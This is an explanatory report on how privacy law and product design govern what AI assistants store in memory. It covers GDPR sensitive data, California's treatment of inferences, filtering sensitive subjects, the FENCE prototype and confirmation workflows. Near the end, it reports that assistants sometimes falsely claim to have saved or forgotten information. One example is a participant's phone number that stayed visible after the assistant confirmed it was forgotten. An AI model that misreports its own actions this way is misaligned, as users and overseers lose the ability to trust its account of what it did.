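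Profiles written in prose may also need explicit consent for details that are not sensitive. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects data as a single set and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. Under that rule, a sentence about a vegetarian "with ongoing health problems who worries about how absences look" could need explicit consent as a whole. If the company stored these details as separate entries, it could remove the health item and keep the others.

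### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

These rules cover which data a company may hold more fully than how well it must reason from them. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then both at the University of Oxford, proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that inferences are "economy class" personal data, because the GDPR protects people least against the conclusions companies draw about them, even though those conclusions now pose more risk than the data people hand over.

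Wachter and Mittelstadt base much of their case on two judgments. In *YS* (2014), about applications for residence permits, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application wasn't itself the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak*, the Court defined personal data more broadly, but it didn't let a candidate use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers. From these judgments, they concluded that the Court sees data protection law as a way to check what goes into an assessment, and leaves the quality of the assessment to other laws. An exam candidate can appeal to the examining body, but someone whom a private company has misjudged often has no equivalent procedure.

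"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right that would cover high-risk inferences, those that threaten privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

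The entry "has a chronic illness" would be hard to justify under any of the three requirements. A request for help with a sick note is a questionable basis for inferring a diagnosis, and the assistant could write the note without one. The inference is also unreliable for rare conditions, because most people who show even a strong cue for one don't have it.

Some scholars think existing law already provides much of the protection needed. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts, so a regulator could already act against a poorly founded inference. In practice, though, accuracy complaints tend to come after an inference has been recorded, from a person who has found it. A 2025 judgment about credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, strengthened people's right to an explanation of how a system used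 their data, and required companies that object on grounds of trade secrecy to let a court or regulator weigh the interests. But that right applies to automated decisions with serious effects, and storing an entry rarely counts as one.

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove criticizes the approach behind both Article 9 and C-184/20. He argues that sensitive categories can't work once software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, and that the law should regulate uses of data according to their harm and risk. For assistants, the law would then focus less on what enters the profile and more on how it is used. But a company doesn't know all the later uses of an entry when it stores it, and a leak can cause harm without any intended use.

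Explaining inferences in advance also assumes that the company knows which ones it will draw. A credit agency does, because it predicts whether people will repay. A language model can write almost anything, and the Reflective Layer produced thousands of inferences from a small group's chats. Nobody could justify each of those beforehand, but a company could justify categories, for example by allowing inferences about preferred answer length and ruling out those about illness. In that form, the proposed right would work for memory and would require very little explanation of individual entries, but the GDPR still does not include it.

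### California's rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes or abilities. The European courts had to reach that position through interpretation. Loomba and Leong conclude that what a system infers about a user can be as regulated as what the user said.

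In March 2022, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that people can ask to see such inferences, including those a business generated internally, if two conditions are met. The business must have drawn the inference from kinds of information that the CCPA lists, and must have used it to create a profile. Looking up a full postal code only to deliver a parcel would fail the second condition. An assistant that saves "Is vegetarian" for later conversations seems to meet both. Under the opinion, businesses don't have to disclose trade secrets, such as the method behind an inference, but they can't use secrecy as a general excuse for withholding the inference itself. Courts usually give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

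California law has a category of sensitive personal information, which includes health, sexual orientation and religious or philosophical beliefs. A business doesn't need permission to collect this information from an adult, but people can tell the business to limit its use, broadly to what an average person would expect from the service they requested. This right doesn't apply if the business handles the information without aiming to infer characteristics about the person. The right might therefore not apply to a system that stored "I have diabetes" word for word and drew no conclusions from it, but it would apply to one that built a health profile.

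The table applies both laws to the possible entries from the example message. No authority has ruled on entries like these, so the classifications are interpretations.

| Possible entry | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| "Has had a fever for three weeks" | Special-category data; usually needs explicit consent | Sensitive personal information; needs notice, and the user may be able to limit its use |
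| "Has a chronic illness" | Special-category data, even if wrong | Sensitive personal information; the user can ask to see the inference |
| "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" | Very likely ordinary personal data | Personal information |
| "Is vegetarian" | Ordinary, unless it reveals a belief or a health condition | Personal information; sensitive only if it reveals a belief or a health condition |
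| "Fears for their job" | Ordinary personal data, created by profiling | Personal information; the user can ask to see the inference |
| "Manager took an absence badly last year" | Also the manager's personal data; the user can't consent for them | Personal information about both people |

In the EU, the company must ask before it keeps the entry about the fever, whereas in California the user has to notice the entry and object. The right to object protects users less with memory than with a form they fill in themselves, because assistants often write entries unasked and users may never see some of them.

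### Children

When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from age 16, or from as young as 13 if a member state chooses. Below that age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The regulation also calls for particular care when companies profile children, and it gives a child's interests more weight against a company's legitimate interests. In the United States, a federal law called COPPA generally requires an online service to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is aimed at them or actually knows that a user is that young.

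An assistant can infer a user's age from a mention of homework or a school year, and a company might want to keep that inference to protect a child. Neither law specifically addresses whether the inference should go in the profile. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has planned guidance on children's data and on legitimate interest for 2026–27, according to IAPP.

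### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission. On 17 November 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a list of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

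The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal only for a holder that can identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council later decided to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

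Even the Commission's version would have done little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which attach profiles to user accounts. It could have mattered more for a company that stores memory for other developers. If that company held "Has a chronic illness" under a random code, and only the developer knew whose code it was, the company might have argued that it wasn't holding personal data.

Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, reports that the proposal does not change the definition of special-category data. A leaked draft had limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have reversed much of C-184/20 and removed many inferences from the scope of Article 9. The Commission dropped that limit, so the judgment would still apply under the reform as proposed.

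Two other proposals concern AI directly. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) argues that this would have changed little, since companies would still have had to weigh their interests against people's rights. The Council rejected the article, but Rudl reports that its October position still allows companies with a legitimate interest to train on personal data under the existing Article 6, subject to a right to object. Objecting is of limited use once a model has been trained on the data, but a company can delete an entry from a profile.

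The other proposal is an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI systems by accident. In a paper on the negotiations, the Presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing. In a May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council went further and stated that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through users' prompts while a system is in use. That would exclude the fever message. The draft also ruled out the exception where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so a company whose assistant stores a user's illness for later use couldn't call the storage accidental. The final law may differ, but neither the exception nor the October position gives companies general permission to store what users say about their health.

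### Guidance and enforcement

Regulators have begun to publish advice on AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks with some independence. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI* lists documents from the European Data Protection Supervisor (November 2025) and from the British, Spanish and Turkish authorities (January to March 2026).

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish regulator AEPD, lists excessive retention and the profiling of an agent's users among the threats. Its suggested measures include separate compartments for memory, filters, strict retention periods and the option to switch storage off. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* adds that the regulator supports "no log" zones and automatic cleaning of long-term memory, and expects systems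 to allow for access and erasure from the start. The guidance is for organizations that use agents to process personal data, and it expressly excludes domestic use. A person chatting with Claude at home is therefore not its main subject, though many of the same measures would suit that case.

Regulators have investigated and fined chatbot makers, but they have not ruled on memory itself. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. In 2025 it fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million over its legal basis, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks. Replika is the nearest precedent because it is built around a relationship that continues from one chat to the next, but the regulator's main findings concerned the service as a whole, not the entries in users'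 profiles. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use personal information from conversations, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

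## Which subjects are kept out of memory

The law lists sensitive kinds of data, but each company decides how its software recognizes and handles them. Some companies keep certain subjects out of memory, while others store them and restrict only how the assistant or the advertising system uses them. The second approach protects users less, because a stored entry can still leak, appear on a shared account or be used for a new purpose after the policy changes.

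### The companies' rules

Claude has the most explicit rule among the large assistants. Since August 2026, Anthropic has by default kept health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas" out of Claude's memory. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice, and the user can then choose to include sensitive topics. The choice affects only later chats. If the user later reverses the choice, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice that accompanies each sensitive entry, so Claude doesn't save such entries on those versions.

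Some information stays out of memory even when the user has opted in. Anthropic lists government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and says Claude won't save these even on request. A leak of such details could do serious harm, and few people need an assistant to remember their passport number. But someone who spends months preparing an asylum application with Claude's help has to explain their status in each new chat.

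The setting is also a single switch for all these subjects, so a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy has to allow entries about religion and politics too. The rule governs only what Claude writes to memory. On paid plans, chat search can still find the conversation in which the user mentioned an illness. Anthropic says it evaluates memory for safety, but its announcement gives no figure for how often memory records a sensitive detail it should have left out.

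OpenAI's stated position has become less protective. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked. As of October 2026, it warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and recommends a temporary chat for anything the user wants to keep out. That advice helps only people who know before they start typing that they will say something private. OpenAI may still train its models not to remember sensitive details, although the audits of saved memories found many of them.

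Google has published a limit on what Gemini brings up, rather than what it stores, when using Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services if the user connects them. According to Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, the model tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss the data if the user asks, which would seem to require access to it. On the feature's help page, Google advertises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world" and names no subject that the feature leaves out. Users must choose to connect the apps, but Gemini's memory of past chats can be on from the start, as it was when Google extended it to all users in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

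Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose the content and ads people see on its platforms. It made an exception for conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, which are most of the GDPR's special categories. In describing the exception, Meta mentioned only ads, not recommended posts or Meta AI's memory. In its instructions for deleting remembered details, Meta gives the example "Forget that I'm a vegan" and names no subject that Meta AI won't save.

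Meta's newer product, Muse, is an agent that can send email, book travel and make purchases. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse won't share conversations or stored data with its ad systems, and that users can tell Muse to forget specific things. It also promotes Muse's ability to act on details a person "only mentioned once". The announcement does not list any subjects excluded from memory.

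According to *What is the Memories feature?*, an undated help page from the French company Mistral, its assistant Vibe saves only what users explicitly state, not what it infers. Mistral designed it not to keep social security or banking data. But the company acknowledges that it can't yet reliably tell sensitive statements from ordinary ones, so anyone who turns memory on must consent to the processing of sensitive data. Someone who only wants Vibe to remember that they prefer bullet-point summaries must also accept that it may record their peanut allergy. This fits poorly with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, though users can refuse and still use Vibe without memory.

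| Assistant | Subjects kept out of memory by default | Kept out even if the user opts in | Other limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (August 2026) | Health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar areas | Government ID and financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status | A notice for each sensitive entry |
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | None listed | None listed | Temporary chats don't add to memory |
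| Gemini's Personal Intelligence (January 2026) | None listed | None listed | Aims not to raise sensitive assumptions unprompted |
| Meta AI (ad policy from December 2025) | None listed | None listed | No ads based on seven sensitive topics |
| Muse (September 2026) | None listed | None listed | No sharing with Meta's ad systems |
| Mistral's Vibe (undated) | Social security and banking data | The same | Says it saves no inferences |

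Apple mostly avoids having to decide which subjects to keep out of memory. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Apple Intelligence handles the requests it can on the user's device and sends harder ones to servers whose contents Apple says it cannot access. This limits how much history Apple can keep for personalization, which reduces both the risk and the benefit to users.

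### How a memory gate works

Enforcing a list of excluded subjects requires a memory gate, a check on what may be saved. Jarvis's gate checks whether a statement describes a lasting fact about the speaker, while a gate for sensitive subjects checks what the statement is about. A classifier labels the message, and the software looks up the rule for each label, then blocks the message from memory or allows it through.

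```
for each new message:
    labels    = classifier lists the subjects in the message
    protected = those labels that the rule keeps out of memory
    if protected is empty:
        let the message go on to the write step
    else:
        block it from memory and tell the user which labels matched
    answer the message in either case
```

The last line matters most to the user. The assistant can still read about the fever to write the sick note, because the gate only keeps the fever out of the profile. Users can therefore get help that depends on a detail without having it saved to memory.

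Any such classifier will miss some sensitive messages and block some harmless ones. Suppose a person sends 2,000 messages, 100 of them sensitive, and a filter catches 90% of the sensitive messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter lets 10 sensitive messages through. Of the 185 messages it blocks, 95 are harmless, slightly more than half, because ordinary messages far outnumber sensitive ones.

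A developer can make the filter stricter, but has to accept more mistakes of the other kind:

| Illustrative filter | Sensitive messages let through, of 100 | Ordinary messages blocked, of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 5% | 10 | 95 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly blocks 15% | 2 | 285 |

Some of the 10 messages that get through may not become entries, since the write step can skip them. Still, one entry about an abortion or a suicide attempt may matter more to the user than 95 forgotten preferences, which is an argument for the stricter filter. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for work might reasonably choose the looser one.

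### What people want an assistant to forget

The companies drew up their own lists, while Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked users. For *What should AI forget?*, they surveyed 146 people in the United States who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. Participants described what they had been doing, what they had disclosed, and when and why they came to want it forgotten, without repeating the sensitive message.

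Some people had shared the information because they needed help with a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health. Others had said more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Advising people to be careful what they type does little to help either group.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Two researchers, coding separately, agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). No new category appeared after the first 96 participants, and the researchers recruited 50 more to check. The comparison with Article 9 of the GDPR in the third column below is an interpretation.

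| Category | What it covers | Within Article 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Details that identify, locate or contact someone | Only genetic and biometric data |
| Health | Symptoms, diagnoses, treatment, disability | Yes |
| Finances | Financial circumstances and activities | No |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Involvement in legal or government processes | No; criminal records have a separate article |
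| Professional identity and career | A specific job or role, or facts that could harm a career | Only union membership |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Sexual, reproductive and bodily experiences | Yes |
| Romantic relationships | Current or desired relationships and their dynamics | Only if it reveals sex life or orientation |
| Family and close relations | Private facts about relatives and household members | No |
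| Risky interpersonal relationships | Tensions with people outside family and romance | No |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosures | Shame, loneliness, fear, despair | Only if it reveals a health condition |
| Negative self-image | Harsh judgments of oneself | No |
| Adverse life events | Victimization, death, other severe events | No |
| Stigmatized or taboo activities | Behavior that others may condemn | No |
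| Cultural and ethnic background | Race, ethnicity, ancestry, heritage | Yes |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, politics, other commitments | Yes |

Most of these subjects fall largely outside Article 9. Xu and colleagues point out that Anthropic doesn't name several of them in Claude's rule either, including emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, conflicts with other people and career-sensitive facts. Perhaps "other similar areas" covers some of them, but a user can't tell whether it does. The categories also split subjects that a simpler list would treat as one. For example, a person may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

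The survey can't show how common these wishes are, because everyone in it had already wanted something forgotten and the researchers deliberately reported no frequencies. But it does show that people who regret a disclosure often regret something the law doesn't single out.

### FENCE

Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a prototype memory gate, from these categories. All 15 categories start out protected, and users uncheck those they want the assistant to remember. When a message matches a protected category, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory and marks it "Vanishing". By default, FENCE deletes the conversation from its own database after 24 hours. Users can extend this to three days or a week, keep the conversation in their history but out of memory ("Protected"), or let it contribute to memory ("Normal"). A banner above the text box lists the categories that triggered the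 protection.

The message about the fever, the manager and the vegetarian dinner would probably match the categories for health, career, and risky interpersonal relationships. FENCE would therefore keep the fever, last year's trouble and the dinner request out of the profile. Leaving out the dinner request wouldn't matter if the dinner was for a guest. But if the user had added "I'm vegetarian, by the way, please remember that", FENCE would exclude that too, unless the user changed the conversation's state.

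FENCE classifies messages on the local computer with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, but sends the conversation to Google's Gemini for the reply. FENCE protects people from their own profile and from others who see their account. The paper explicitly excludes provider-side threats, such as training on chats, staff access and breaches.

To measure how well models could apply the categories, the researchers assembled 1,300 messages. They used 750 synthetic messages and 300 from real chats to represent the categories, and added 250 that weren't sensitive. Three researchers decided whether each category applied to each message, which gave 19,500 decisions, and the majority view served as the right answer. The last column below is calculated from Xu and colleagues' balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on labels that apply and labels that don't.

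| Model | Correct labels found | Share of its labels that were correct | Labels wrongly applied, of those that didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6% | 43.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (used in FENCE) | 81.7% | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% | 6.1% |

The model inside FENCE missed nearly one label in five. Larger models missed far fewer, but using one means sending every message to another company's server to be classified, unless the assistant's provider runs the gate itself. All four models did much worse where the three researchers had disagreed, for example over whether a severe workplace injury counts as an adverse life event. Better models may not fix those cases, since people don't agree on the answer.

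These percentages count labels, but users care about which conversations are kept out of memory. Confusing health with emotional vulnerability makes no difference to a user who protects both. However, FENCE excludes entire conversations, so the classifier has more chances to make a mistake in a long one. If errors are independent, the illustrative filter that wrongly blocks 5% of ordinary messages has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 messages (1 − 0.95²⁰). Under the same assumption, a filter that catches 90% of sensitive messages will catch at least one of two 99% of the time. Judging whole conversations therefore heavily favors privacy over usefulness.

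### The 15-person comparison

Xu and colleagues tested FENCE with 15 people who had each wanted an assistant not to retain something. Each participant did the same task twice, in varied order, once with ordinary controls for viewing and deleting entries and once with FENCE added. The task was a fictional scenario based on an incident from the participant's own past, so nobody had to enter the real information again.

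With the ordinary controls, only three of the 15 found the memory page, even though they were trying to get rid of something. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. The questionnaires afterwards gave these results:

| Measure | Median with ordinary controls | Median with FENCE | People who rated FENCE higher / the same / lower | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
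| Understanding what memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 0.028 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10 / 3 / 2 | 0.036 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2 / 6 / 7 | 0.288 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equivalent. It is adjusted here because the researchers made four comparisons. By the usual threshold of 0.05, FENCE did better on every measure except mental effort. In interviews, people explained that they had less to monitor but more to configure.

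The clearest gain was in understanding why the system had or hadn't saved something, and a banner reading "Health" would plausibly achieve that. The evidence that protection didn't make the system less useful is much weaker. It consists of participants' agreement that the system met their needs and their lower reported frustration. But participants were told to assume that they didn't want the information kept, and the session lasted an hour. The harm from a missing memory appears weeks later, when the assistant suggests a restaurant that can't serve the user. A longer trial would have to count such suggestions.

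Four participants left all 15 categories protected, and the other 11 removed protection from at least one. One of the 11 wanted the assistant to remember their professional background because they were tired of explaining it. This supports letting people choose, and suggests that some people will change a strict default, at least when the choice is part of the setup. People who skip through a setup screen at home may behave differently from people with a researcher watching.

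Xu and colleagues defend the strict default by arguing that omissions are easier to fix than unwanted records. If the gate wrongly leaves something out, the user can add it later, but if unwanted information gets in, the user may never know whether deletion removed every trace. This seems right for most preferences. It is less convincing for an allergy, because a user who believes the assistant has recorded it may not check the recipe.

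### Where lists of subjects fail

A list of excluded subjects works best when a single message states a sensitive fact. Suppose an assistant learns, in three separate chats, that someone leaves work early on Fridays in winter, is never free on Saturdays and doesn't eat pork or shellfish. A classifier that reads each message separately could let all three through, because two concern a schedule and one concerns food. Together they suggest that the person is an observant Jew. FENCE classifies messages as they arrive and has no stated check on conclusions that the memory software later draws from permitted messages.

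A second gate could check each proposed entry before the software saves it, and reject "Is Jewish" even if every message behind it was harmless. This would be worth doing, especially for background synthesis, but it wouldn't help if the profile kept the three ordinary facts and a later model drew the conclusion from them. To prevent that, the gate would have to check what the whole profile might reveal, and so make the inference it was meant to keep out. The software could discard the result, but people would have to trust it to do so.

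Lists of excluded subjects also treat the profile's owner as the person to protect. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. This helps both the host and a guest with a nut allergy, but a diet may reveal a guest's religion or illness, and the guest has made no choice about Muse. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions direct Muse to map users' contacts, including people who don't use it. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that Facebook's privacy policy also provides for recording what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, so information about a user's health could be recorded because a cousin mentioned it, even if the user never did.

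FENCE has a category for family members' private information, but the user decides whether to protect it. One participant noticed that the label "personal identifying information" made people think only of themselves. A better rule might be stricter about other people by default. For example, an assistant could keep "Dinner for six, one guest can't eat nuts" for the task and discard the guest's name afterwards.

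Software can also attach a sensitive fact to the wrong person. Venkatachary describes Gemini inferring that a user was a heavy metal fan from a receipt for concert tickets, which were a present for the user's brother. With a pharmacy receipt, the same mistake could put a relative's illness in the user's profile. A subject filter would catch this only by recognizing that the entry is about health, and a user who has opted in has turned that protection off.

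Context can make a correctly labeled subject harmless. A FENCE participant who wrote fiction wanted the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, which the gate could reasonably flag as trauma. Participants also didn't want to lose all the useful work in a months-long chat because it contained one private remark. One suggested removing only the identifying details, which would preserve more but require the software to find every sentence that depends on them.

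Keeping health information out of memory harms some people. A blind user may want every image described, and a person with dyslexia may want short paragraphs, without explaining why in each new chat. Interviews with disabled users support this. By default, Claude may not remember a health-related need until the user finds the setting that allows it, and that setting also allows every other subject on the list. A separate switch for each subject would help, although "health" would still cover both a nut allergy and a history of depression. Exceptions for single items, which Xu and colleagues recommend, come closer to what people seem to want.

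An assistant can often record what a person needs without recording the medical condition behind it. "Describe images in words" is enough to make the next answer accessible, and "Suggest recipes without gluten" is enough for meal suggestions. Someone could still infer a condition from such an entry, so Article 9 may still apply, but the entry reveals less than a diagnosis and stays useful even if the diagnosis was wrong. However, a person asking about a new medicine may need the assistant to know the actual illness.

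### Inferences made for safety

Companies also infer things about users to protect them, and users have less choice about this. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours when the person is active, their patterns of use and their stated age. If it classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, for example on sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie through an outside verification company.

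OpenAI states that turning memory off doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". The same applies to temporary chats. OpenAI distinguishes these uses from personalization, but if ChatGPT can draw on information from an earlier conversation, that information is memory in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't define a high-risk situation or specify what context the company keeps for this purpose, or for how long.

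Such inferences can help protect users. Children lie about their age, so asking for a birthday protects few of them. Signs of danger can also be spread over several conversations. Someone may write one evening that they want to die, and the next day ask in a new chat how much of a medicine is safe to take. An assistant that sees only the second message may answer it as a routine question. A safeguard that people can switch off would fail some of those who need it most, such as a teenager hiding their distress.

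However, a record that someone may be suicidal is among the most sensitive things a company could hold, and a person in crisis may have opened a temporary chat because they wanted no record. If people learn that temporary chats can still leave one, some will say less, including some who would have accepted help. A company could also stretch "safety" to cover more and more uses. In the EU, it would also need an Article 9 exception to keep such a record.

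Age prediction also makes errors. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 5% of an assistant's users are minors and that age prediction, like the earlier filter, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. For every 90 minors it identified, it would mistake 95 adults for minors. Those adults would have to accept a restricted assistant or hand over an image of their face, so a system meant to protect people would collect more data about many of them. OpenAI's real rates may be better or worse, but any system that errs on the side of caution will wrongly flag many adults.

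An age estimate can be reduced to a single yes or no, shown to the user and corrected, so there seems little reason to hide it. A crisis record is harder to show, because telling users that the system considers them suicidal could itself do harm. That doesn't mean the company needs to keep the record for long, put it in the profile or let other features read it. Storing the record separately and deleting it after a short time would preserve most of the benefit in the example of the two chats, which are only a day apart. If OpenAI already does this, publishing the time limit would let users judge the practice without helping anyone evade it.

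## How users can be asked to confirm what is saved

An assistant can ask the user to approve, correct or reject a proposed entry before saving it. This lets a user keep a nut allergy and leave out a diagnosis, whereas a filter for health information would block both. ChatGPT and Claude have mostly notified users after saving an entry, so the evidence on asking first comes largely from research prototypes.

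### Four ways to involve the user

An assistant can tell users about an entry after saving it, ask them before saving it, collect pending entries for them to review from time to time, or follow a rule they set once.

| Design | What the user has to do | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after saving | Spot the notice, judge the entry and undo it if it is wrong | The entry stays |
| Question before saving | Answer while busy with something else | The software saves nothing |
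| Periodic review | Set aside time to go through a list | The entries wait, then expire |
| Standing rule | Decide in advance which kinds of entry to allow | The rule keeps applying |

A notice interrupts the user least, but it appears only after the entry has been saved to the profile. Someone checking the wording of a sick note can easily miss a line reading "Memory updated". Xu and colleagues cite the principle, from work on AI agents, that an action people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than one they approve beforehand. A notice with an "Undo" button meets that standard for a preferred answer length, but less clearly for a diagnosis, because the user may doubt that it has been deleted.

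Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present *MemoSync*, a system for coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software with some independence. Before the agent starts on a request, MemoSync lists the new entries it proposes. The developer accepts, edits or dismisses each one, and MemoSync saves only the changes the developer approves. The developer also chooses whether each entry applies to all of their work, one project or one session. A yes-or-no question leaves this scope open, so a user who agrees to vegetarian suggestions for this week's dinners could end up with them permanently.

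The researchers had first interviewed 12 developers, all of whom wanted the agent to ask before writing to memory. One had found more than a thousand lines in a coding agent's memory list, many of them about how the agent had carried out past tasks.

Periodic review lets the user decide at a calmer moment and see related entries side by side. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for part of this review. When the user adds a new fact to a list, the tool highlights existing items that may conflict with it, explains why, and suggests edits for the user to accept or reject. In the Mem0 example, this would give the user a chance to keep "Often cooks steak" before a vegetarian dinner request erased it. However, people forget details before a later review. A week after the sick note, the user may not remember what "last year" referred to, so each pending entry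 needs a link to its source messages.

Some prototypes go further and let users select the information themselves. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) turns pieces of a conversation into objects on the screen. The user can hide an object from the model, edit or delete it, combine several into a summary, or drag one into another conversation. Clicking on a summary shows the original text, so the user can see where it came from. According to Xu and colleagues, Memolet, which Ryan Yen and Jian Zhao presented in 2024, lets users select information from earlier conversations and specify how to reuse it. These designs give people a lot of control but require more work than most would do for everyday tasks like a sick note or a dinner. The *Memory Sandbox* paper reports no user study, so it shows that such controls are possible but not that people would keep using them.

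A standing rule, such as the protected categories in FENCE, takes the least effort over time but can't cover every case. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study about AI companions, therefore recommends combining standing agreements, corrections and topic restrictions with occasional questions. Some interviewees wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, and some wanted to be able to edit the stored memories. The study also distinguishes between permission to keep a fact, permission to mention it, and permission to let it influence an answer silently. "Remember this?" could refer to any of the three, so a user who says yes may mean to grant only one.

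### From a candidate to an entry

The four designs can work together in a single procedure. A standing rule handles the clear cases, and the user decides the rest.

```
for each candidate entry:
    if a standing rule forbids it:
        discard it
    else if it is ordinary, stated or observed,
            and a standing rule allows it:
        write it
    else:
        mark it PENDING and keep it out of the assistant's reach
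        show its wording, source messages, purpose, scope and end date
        user says yes:    CONFIRMED   write it
        user edits it:    CORRECTED   check the new wording, then write it
        user says no:     REJECTED    discard it
        no answer:        EXPIRED     discard it
after any write:
    check that it succeeded, then tell the user and offer "Undo"
```

"Ordinary" here means not sensitive. An inferred or sensitive entry therefore needs an answer from the user unless they have already given specific consent for that kind of entry, and silence does not count as an answer.

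Software that stores a guess such as "Has a chronic illness" for a month while waiting for the user's answer has effectively recorded it without confirmation. Pending entries should therefore stay out of the model's context, and sensitive ones should be deleted when the chat ends. Others might be kept for a week, until the next review.

A correction replaces the assistant's wording with the user's, so the entry becomes stated information and the software can drop the original guess. The new wording still needs checking, because a user might change "Is vegetarian" to "Cook vegetarian when my sister visits", which is more accurate but includes information about the sister. For confirmed entries, the software should keep the date and the text of the prompt so the company can prove the user agreed.

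The last step prevents a common false report, in which a language model writes "I'll remember that" when no software has saved anything. Jarvis announces a save only after the write has succeeded. Xu and colleagues argue that the record of what happened to an entry should come from the software, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system did. One of their participants, using the ordinary memory controls, asked the assistant to forget a phone number and received a confirmation. The participant then asked for the number as a test. The assistant claimed not to remember it, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the claim.

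The rule about silence matters because current systems often get it wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can tell a proposal the user accepted from one the user ignored. In one example, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking first. The user agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in the other. When a new pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it outright only if the user agreed, and otherwise check with the user.

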